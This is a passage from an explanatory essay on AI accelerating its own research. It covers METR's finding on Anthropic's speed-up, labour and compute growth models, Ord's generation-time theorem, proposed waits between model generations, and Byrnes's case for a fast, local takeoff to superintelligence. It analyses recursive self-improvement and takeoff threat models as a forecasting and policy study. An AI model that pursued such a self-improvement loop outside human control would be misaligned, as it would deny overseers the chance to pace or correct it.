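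Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the investigation for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they did not ask to try these models themselves.

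Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup was 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main evidence Anthropic could publish is its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index has no natural unit, so a gain of ten points near the top of the scale may represent more or less progress than ten points lower down. The factor of 1.9 therefore depends on an assumption about how difficulty is spread among the tasks. Other assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data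 about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The rise could also come from a single jump. Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than Opus, Anthropic's previous best, and one unusually big step would not mean that research had permanently sped up. Mowshowitz thinks this was a reasonable reading of the public models, but that the scores of newer, unreleased models rule it out. A mixture is still possible, since *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also matched the scores quite well.

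### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much AI contributed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

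The 80% figure is the most important one for self-improvement but the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so METR could publish its conclusion about AI's share but not its reasons.

In Liu and colleagues' survey's terms, the improver changes at Anthropic because each new model takes over part of the research, whereas AIDE² used the same agent as the improver throughout. METR's comparison of two periods can't isolate the effect of the models, because staff and computing power changed along with them. A swap test could do so by having similar research teams work with an older and a newer model for several months on the same computing budget, but nobody has run one on this scale.

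METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

### Why doubled progress needs more than doubled labour

To speed up research, a company needs more than faster researchers. They also need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. Economists often describe output from two such inputs with a Cobb-Douglas formula. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

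progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Progress means the rate at which software for AI improves. Labour includes work by both people and AI, and compute means the computing power for experiments. The exponents determine how much each input matters. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by only 2^0.55, or 1.46, because the additional ideas have to be tested on the same computers.

| Labour | Research compute | Rate of software progress |
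|---|---|---|
| × 2 | unchanged | × 1.5 |
| × 3.5 | unchanged | × 2.0 |
| × 10 | unchanged | × 3.5 |
| × 2 | × 2 | × 2.0 |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a similar formula to work back in three steps from METR's result to the labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

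Models improve through better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If training compute still contributes one, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from software, so software must improve three times as fast. If software used to provide two thirds of the progress, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

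Cotra then assumes that labour and research compute matter equally, so both exponents are 0.5. If research compute stays on its old trend, the factor by which labour has to rise is the square of the factor by which software progress speeds up, which comes to between four and nine. Greenblatt's exponents would give a factor of about 3.5 to 7.4.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose a year of progress at the old pace makes the next discoveries take 50% more labour, and growth in staff and computing power used to make up for this. At twice the pace, one year uses up two years' worth of ideas. The next discoveries then take 1.5², or 2.25, times as much labour, but the usual growth covers only a factor of 1.5. The uplift therefore has to be 1.5 times larger to keep progress at its new speed, which turns a range of four to nine into six to 13.5. Cotra does not give these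 figures, but reaches a similar estimate of about ten.

An uplift of ten would mean researchers get ten days of work done each day, across all their tasks. Cotra stresses that this is worth much more than giving each researcher nine colleagues, since a team of ten does not get ten times as much done as one person.

The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If software and training compute contribute equally, and with no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find, a doubling of progress implies an uplift of nine. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, software has to contribute 1.8 units, and the uplift is about three. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 implies an uplift between 1.4 and 23. Cotra's starting point also attributes the whole doubling to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's part at 1.7, which would reduce the uplift from nine to about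 six.

### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

Cotra argues that the speed-up could compound. If it does, an extrapolation that Cotra calls "naive" leads to superintelligence within a year.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The speed-up also surprised some forecasters who had tried to model it. Three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7x speed-up by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues. They now expect that by some time in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

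One measured acceleration does not show that the next will be as large. AI might speed up research tenfold by taking over coding, but it will not necessarily speed it up another tenfold if the remaining work is choosing problems, which the models are worse at. Whether the gains compound also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how long each round of improvement takes.

### Staff estimates of their own speed

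Cotra's figure of ten is close to what Anthropic's staff have reported. In informal polls on the company's messaging system in October 2026, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI.

METR treated the October polls as very loose evidence because staff voted by adding emoji to a message. Anthropic thought the true figure in March was somewhat lower than four, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

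People may also mean different things by "four times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having employees who work without AI but do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The essay considers an uplift of four in this sense very unlikely. Cotra's ten is an uplift in the same strict sense, so a truthful report of writing code 12 times faster may be only weak evidence for it.

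Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic cited one in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. In a review that May, METR (2026) said the survey provided little evidence about the risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

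### Tadepalli's reply

Cotra's calculation assumes that research compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli thinks this is unlikely. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas ready to test has a strong reason to give them more computers. Suppose AI makes labour K times as productive and the company increases research compute by the same factor. Then

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

so doubled labour and doubled compute are enough to double software progress. Labour contributes a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. Measured by the exponents, 55% of the acceleration comes from AI's labour and 45% from the additional computers. Applied to the 80% that METR attributes to AI, this leaves 44% for AI itself and 36% for compute.

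This would also shrink Cotra's estimate. Before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, the company would need an uplift of only two or three, rather than Cotra's four to nine, to make software progress two or three times as fast.

METR's findings are consistent with this explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can run more small experiments without enlarging its main training runs. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Anthropic's spending grows about fourfold a year by You's figure, but that figure can't settle whether the explanation is right because it also includes the cost of serving customers. METR did not verify how Anthropic divides its computing power. It had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic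 dropped that check partway through.

Tadepalli's weakest assumption is that additional compute always costs the same. In practice, Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that Tadepalli accepts this. Even so, AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling.

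METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If AI had never helped, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the additional compute, so AI arguably caused that part of the acceleration too. But Tadepalli's division is more useful for estimating how fast the loop can go from here. To raise K from two to ten in this model, Anthropic would need five times as much research compute, on top of the growth already under way, and it can't add chips as quickly as it can give its researchers new software.

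### What the loop knows about itself

To help with AI research, Claude needs to know a lot about how people train models, but very little about what its own weights do, such as which ones store French grammar. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude went through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, and found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes. This took about two hours instead of two or three days.

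*My picture of the present in AI* reports that code at AI companies is often poorly understood, even by the models that wrote it. Much AI research can tolerate this because an unreliable experimental program does little damage, AI makes testing easy, and researchers usually try ideas in small, separate projects that both they and the models can follow.

Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed without a system that contains a full description of itself. This is evidence against Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that substantial self-improvement requires such a system. They could reply that people still supply much of the judgement, and that self-improvement might stall without human involvement.

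Self-knowledge that helped a model discard bad ideas before testing them would be especially valuable if Tadepalli is right about compute. If the model ruled out half of all experiments without losing any good ones, that would have the same effect as doubling the research compute, which makes progress 37% faster in Greenblatt's formula.

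## How fast the loop can run: growth models and generation time

Economists and AI researchers use growth models to study whether an acceleration like the one at Anthropic could continue. These models relate the speed of progress to the level AI has already reached. They give fairly similar conditions for a loop to accelerate, but until recently most of them left out how long each pass through the loop takes.

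### The growth equation

Let A be the ability of AI systems on some numerical scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that many of the models share:

dA/dt = kAʳ

The left side is the speed of progress. The constant k sets the general pace, and r determines how much the speed rises as AI improves. If A doubles, the speed becomes 2ʳ times as high. There are three regimes:

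- If r is less than 1, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If r equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. Yudkowsky's equation from 2008, dy/dt = my, is this case.
- If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times add up to a finite total. A therefore passes every finite level before a certain date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called an asymptote, and mathematicians say that A has a singularity there.

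Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. The solution is (1 + 0.2t)⁵ for r = 0.8, eᵗ for r = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.2t)⁵ for r = 1.2.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | Vertical asymptote |

The three curves are close together after one year, so a rough measure of AI ability could easily fail to distinguish them while there is still time to react.

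Few people expect real systems to follow the third curve to the end. Its first doubling takes nearly eight months and each later one is 13% shorter than the one before, so the 31st takes less than four days and the 61st less than an hour and a half. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape long before it becomes vertical. The equation could still describe a long stretch of progress well, just as exponential growth describes bacteria until they run out of food.

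The value of r also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A singularity is harder to create or remove by changing the scale, because if A grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But METR's time horizon could create one, because it would become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test, even though the system might still lack other abilities.

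### Crowding and harder ideas

To estimate r, economists ask what research output depends on. Many use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and represents crowding, since people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, A's percentage growth rate falls by 24% each time A doubles.

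With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth therefore slows down. AI researchers change this, because better software provides more of them. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available for research. If AI does all the research, then L = CA, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

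dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. For example, r is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and 0.8 if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7. Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, that is, if the benefit of additional researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

This model shows why Good's intelligence explosion might not happen. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last even though AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. However, AI researchers in the model increase in number but not in ability, so Ord suggests treating it as something of a lower bound.

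Estimates of r are comparable only if they use the same definition. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose 2025 work Ord discusses, use r for λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Both versions exceed 1 in the same circumstances, but their values differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and Eth and Davidson's is 1.5.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

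Two METR researchers wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other economists, and METR (2026) publicised it in July. The paper asks if AI could keep accelerating its own progress while the number of people and chips stayed the same. The answer is yes if

(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI ability) > 1

The return to research is λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third of what it was the year before. Research effort, which combines staff and computing power, has also roughly tripled each year. The estimated return is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

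The paper measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a tripling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about seven points. With a return of 1, research effort also has to triple for efficiency to keep growing at the same rate, so each point of AI ability must raise research effort by about 15%. Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, the paper estimates that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a seven-point gain multiplies research effort by less than two, so progress would gradually slow down if companies stopped adding people and chips.

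This verdict is fragile. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about three to ten times a year, depending partly on which stages of training they cover. If research effort still triples each year, they lead to very different thresholds:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
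| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The estimated return of 9% per point is below the threshold in the first two rows, about equal to it in the third and above it in the last. Research effort may also have started to grow faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. METR describes the calibration as "very loose" and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues add that the 9% return appears to be rising.

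A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI might improve one part of training very quickly until it can't be improved further, and the remaining parts would then determine the pace. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. AI might also become much better at tasks that a computer can check, including much of AI research, without improving as much at other work.

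AI progress can be fast even below the threshold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power available for AI grows each year by a factor of 1.5 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from growing investment and three from better algorithms, for a combined factor of about ten. The gains from hardware and investment would continue for a time even if AI contributed nothing to research. Better AI also earns more money, which buys more chips, but this loop through the economy is slower.

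### When experiments need scarce computing power

The derivation of r left out the computing power that research needs for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments.

How much this slows a loop depends on how well research labour can replace experiments. A common formula for research effort R is

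R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is labour, E is computing power for experiments, and ρ describes how easily one replaces the other. The table shows what happens if E stays at 1 while AI multiplies labour.

| | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour replaces experiments well (ρ = ½) | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | None |
| Intermediate case (ρ close to 0) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| Labour replaces experiments poorly (ρ = −1) | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

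The middle row is a Cobb-Douglas formula like those Cotra and Tadepalli applied to Anthropic. In the last row, even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could at most double the research effort, because they would spend their time waiting for computers.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour and computing power can replace each other in AI research. They could in the paper's basic model, but not in a second model that allowed for the growing size of leading AI models. Which result is right depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If they can, better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and the bottleneck eases by itself. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest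 AI model, it needs more computing power with every generation.

Even the intermediate case can reverse the outcome. Suppose r would be 1.2 without a bottleneck, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, and computing power for experiments stays fixed, then

r = 1 + 0.55 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.93

and the loop no longer accelerates. In the last row of the table, a system that could tell in advance which half of the experiments were useless would raise the limit from two to four, while adding more researchers would achieve almost nothing.

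### Ord's theorem

The growth equation treats improvement as a continuous flow, but an AI system improves in rounds. Somebody has to build and test the better version before it can help with the next. Ord therefore replaces the equation with a series of rounds, where the nth takes time Tₙ, the generation time, and adds ΔAₙ to the system's ability. Ord's theorem states that A becomes infinite in finite time if and only if

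- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total, and
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

In the proof, each round adds a finite amount to A, so A can become infinite only after infinitely many rounds. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time only if their lengths have a finite sum. If they do and the gains sum to infinity, A becomes infinite in that time.

Even enormous gains per round cannot produce a singularity if the rounds stay the same length. Under the equation dA/dt = A², for example, A becomes infinite after one year if it starts at 1. If A² is instead added to A once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then over three million. A grows extremely fast but is still finite after any number of years. Conversely, a loop with small gains per round can have a singularity if its rounds shorten quickly enough.

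To see how much the length of the rounds matters, suppose each round brings a modest gain, doubling A, and the first round takes 12 months.

| Length of later rounds | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 120 months | 240 months | 1,200 months |
| 12/n months for round n | 35 | 43 | 62 |
| Half as long as the round before | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Half as long, but never under one month | 28.5 | 38.5 | 118.5 |

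Only the third row has a singularity, because its total never exceeds 24 months. The rounds in the second row also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total eventually passes any limit. In the last row, the first four rounds take 22.5 months and every later one takes a month. For ten doublings, the last row looks much like the third. After that, its growth is exponential, although a system that doubles every month would still improve about 4,000-fold in a year.

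Ord considers a minimum generation time very likely. Growth would then start as an exponential at human speed and become faster than exponential while AI shortened the rounds of improvement. Once the rounds could not get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as the system ran out of possible improvements. This applies to progress made over many rounds, not to the kind of single discovery that Byrnes expects could cause a fast takeoff without a loop.

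Ruling out a singularity is only mildly reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast and never sped it up further, people would still have to cope with a decade of progress every year. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether a singularity lies ahead, because that depends on how gains and generation times change afterwards.

### The same gain at different speeds

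*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to show how much generation time matters. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi's team to control the reaction. The doubling took this long because about 0.6% of the neutrons from splitting atoms appeared only after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same factor of 1.0006 on their own, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

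Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a similar factor for AI development:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. R now measures how far one small gain leads to another. Gains amplify from one cycle to the next if R is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, more money or staff speeds up progress without changing R, so rapid progress alone does not show that a loop is amplifying itself.

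However fast the research, the growth rate of the amplified gains cannot exceed

ln R / τ

where τ is the time before an improvement returns as better research. If R is 1.5 and τ is six months, a gain can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold per year. If τ falls to one month, the maximum is 130-fold per year.

The factor can also exceed 1 for a group of companies when it is below 1 for each of them. Suppose a gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large at the same company and 0.5 times as large at the other. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but together they have a factor of 1.1. This is a version of Hanson's point from 2008 that improvements spread between projects.

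Burtsev illustrates the model with a delay of six months and various values of a. Going from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback. Because the fastest transition is shorter than the delay, all the feedback during it comes from systems below the AGI threshold. These times are not forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ, and Burtsev chose where to place AGI and superintelligence on the scale.

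### How long each kind of loop takes

Generation time depends on which part of the system changes.

| What changes | Typical time for one round | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Hours or days | Running the new version on test tasks |
| Weights of an existing model, by fine-tuning | Days | Preparing examples, training, and checking that the model has not lost other abilities |
| A new model | Months | Experiments, a large training run, and testing |
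| Chips | Years | Design, manufacture, and sometimes a new factory |

The boundaries are approximate. Ord gives times ranging from seconds, for designing a better scaffold, to decades, for designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology that prints the finest patterns on current chips. Seconds is plausible for writing a change to a scaffold, but not for testing it on long tasks.

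The fastest loops also seem to have the least room for improvement. At the pace of its eight-day run, AIDE² could test about 2,000 scaffold rewrites in six months, but it made most of its gains in the first 47. Ord likewise expects a loop that changes only the scaffold to level off quickly. A new model may then make further scaffold improvements possible, because it can use tools and strategies its predecessor could not. Over several years, the pace would therefore depend mainly on the slower loop that produces new models, with bursts of quick improvement after each one.

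Speeding up researchers can shorten the slower loop only so much, because the other steps still take time (Amdahl's law). Suppose a new model takes six months: two for programming and analysis, three for training runs and one for testing. If AI does the programming and analysis ten times as fast, the total falls to 4.2 months. Even if that work took no time, the total would still be four months. More efficient algorithms could shorten the training runs too, but developers have tended to use such savings to train larger models. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

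Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of the chip loop was one of the earliest models of this kind. He imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers and then work twice as fast because they run on those computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years. But faster thinking does not make a factory quicker to build or a chemical process quicker to finish, so a chip loop would probably reach its minimum generation time early.

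### Deliberate waits

A developer can also lengthen the loop on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes laws that would require a developer that had trained a significantly more capable model to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. He compares the wait to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

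A fixed wait between rounds has more effect as the rounds get shorter. Sixty days would lengthen a six-month round by a third and triple a one-month round. In the example where each round takes half as long as the last, waits of two months between the ten rounds would raise the total from 24 months to 42. The waits would also remove the singularity, because every round that depended on the previous model would be delayed by two months.

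In practice a wait would cause less delay than this, because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives further estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The project's figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

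| Wait before each new model helps with research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock. They used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their results do not independently confirm the others. The delays grow at later milestones because slower research early on also postpones the systems that would have sped up later research.

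Anthropic has separately postponed pretraining, the long stage before fine-tuning, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will not begin before January. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

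The difference between six weeks and three days makes sense because the company is delaying only one training run, while research on better methods continues and can make that run more productive when it starts. A delay before every new model would affect the loop repeatedly. The estimate is also weak evidence about how useful the delay is for safety. Anthropic's stated reason was to deal with safety and security concerns before training, and six weeks may be enough for some of that work.

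Critics consider even the repeated waits far too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers a case in which a takeoff needs six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would delay it by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. Lifland is more positive about the method but recommends a wait of more than 90 days.

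The rule's effect would also depend heavily on which models it covered. The AI Futures Project's estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, but Amodei's proposal covers models with significantly greater capabilities. A developer that improved its models in many small steps might therefore rarely have to wait, unless the rule counted the steps together.

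## Byrnes's proposal: a brain-like learner that needs little further research

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a takeoff could be fast without the loop that growth models describe, in which each round of improvement helps with the next. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that somebody will eventually find a learning algorithm like the one in the human brain, and that a small group could then get from an obscure prototype to superintelligence within two years, on cheap hardware. He guessed that the algorithm was probably 5 to 25 years away. He doesn't recommend looking for it, and hopes that those who do will fail until people know how to make the result safe.

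### One algorithm for many skills

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. *Foom & Doom 1* describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, like an untrained neural network. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and the same kind of tissue learns to see, speak and plan. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small. People with this one design invented farming, science and computers, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and the simulations based on them are only toy models.

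A program that ran this algorithm would be a de novo system, not an upload. It would copy only the brain's general layout and its rules for changing connections. It would start with random weights and nobody's memories, so it would have to learn from experience, as a baby does. Its makers would have to understand how the cortex learns, but they would not need to scan a brain.

Byrnes expects such a system to learn a new job by starting work and figuring it out along the way, much as a person learns to steer an unfamiliar robot within a few hours. To prepare a language model to run a restaurant, developers might instead collect emails and files from people who have run one, or build a simulated restaurant for reinforcement learning. People open their first restaurant without either kind of preparation. A brain-like learner's weights would keep changing as it worked, which would make it hard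 to test, because it might fail to understand something during the test and work it out later.

### Learning without imitation

Training a language model on certain words in a certain context makes it more likely to write those words in that context. Byrnes thinks people mostly learn differently. Someone who hears a puzzling remark will usually ask what it means rather than start repeating it. They may learn to predict what the speaker would say, but that does not make them say it too. Byrnes's example of learning with nothing to imitate is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which a group of children created without having grown up with a grammatical language. He is sure a language model trained from random weights on text without any grammar would never begin to write grammatically.

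This difference explains why Byrnes expects most of the research to come before the first impressive results. A language model quickly learns much of what people know by imitating them, but imitation gives it no clear way to go far beyond that. A brain-like learner would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did starting from random play. He thinks an algorithm that could reach human understanding this way could surpass it with more training and very little further research.

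### Thirty person-years

Byrnes guesses that reaching superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research after the new kind of AI first does something impressive that language models cannot do. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of research in two years. *Foom & Doom 1* contrasts this estimate with the scenario *AI 2027*, which puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

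A human-level learner would have obvious room for improvement. Its makers could give it more neurons, run it faster, copy it, and combine what the copies learn. A critic could reply that developers would already have used these advantages to make up for a weaker algorithm, leaving none for a sudden jump. Byrnes answers that something would then have to hold the system back through hundreds of person-years of work after it first became impressive, and he cannot think of what that would be. Researchers who got stuck on details could look them up in some 100,000 existing papers about the brain.

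He also expects training to be cheap, at about a thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the new system would take 2 × 10²². Ten high-end chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need

2 × 10²² / (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 23 days, if they ran at full efficiency. Byrnes himself expects a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that.

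Byrnes even suggests that a single gaming chip might be enough, though training on it could take many months. One commenter objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Even with only one two-bit weight for every 100 connections, a network's weights would take up 250 gigabytes, while a top gaming chip has 32 gigabytes of memory. Ten data-centre chips could hold that much, but not the 100,000 gigabytes needed for one eight-bit weight per connection. Running the learner on so few chips therefore depends on the algorithm being much more compact than the brain.

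### Takeoff without a loop

To explain why he doesn't need recursive self-improvement, Byrnes uses a formula that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People who expect language models to cause a fast takeoff usually assume recalcitrance is high and rising, but that effort will rise faster because AI will do the research. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to drop when somebody finds the right algorithm. If recalcitrance fell from 10 to 0.1 while effort stayed the same, progress would become 100 times as fast with no help from AI.

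Byrnes also expects the takeoff to be local. Few people would take an interest in an algorithm that could do less than a language model, and its developers would not need customers or investors to pay for computing. He therefore doubts that they would release anything before they had superintelligence. A single training run might take the system from irrelevant to superintelligent. A group that was far ahead and kept its algorithm secret could choose to slow down, but he thinks this would realistically gain only months.

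Recursive self-improvement could still happen, but Byrnes thinks it would only shorten the last part of an already short period. He expects an AI that does excellent AI research to have a general ability to figure things out, so it will also be excellent at other work. He disagrees on this point with Yudkowsky, who gave far more weight to AI improving AI.

The argument therefore doesn't require the AI to understand itself, because its makers would supply the understanding. But the AI would be well placed to gain some self-understanding, because its program would be short and it could read both the program and the research behind it. Like any learned system, it would learn little about its own weights this way.

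The small amount of compute needed for training would matter more than the short program. If one full run takes ten chips about three weeks, a data centre with 100,000 chips could test 10,000 changes to the learning algorithm at the same time. The makers of a new language model need months to test a single large run. If Byrnes is right about how little compute training needs, the self-improvement loop he treats as an afterthought could be very fast.

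### Would weaker versions come first?

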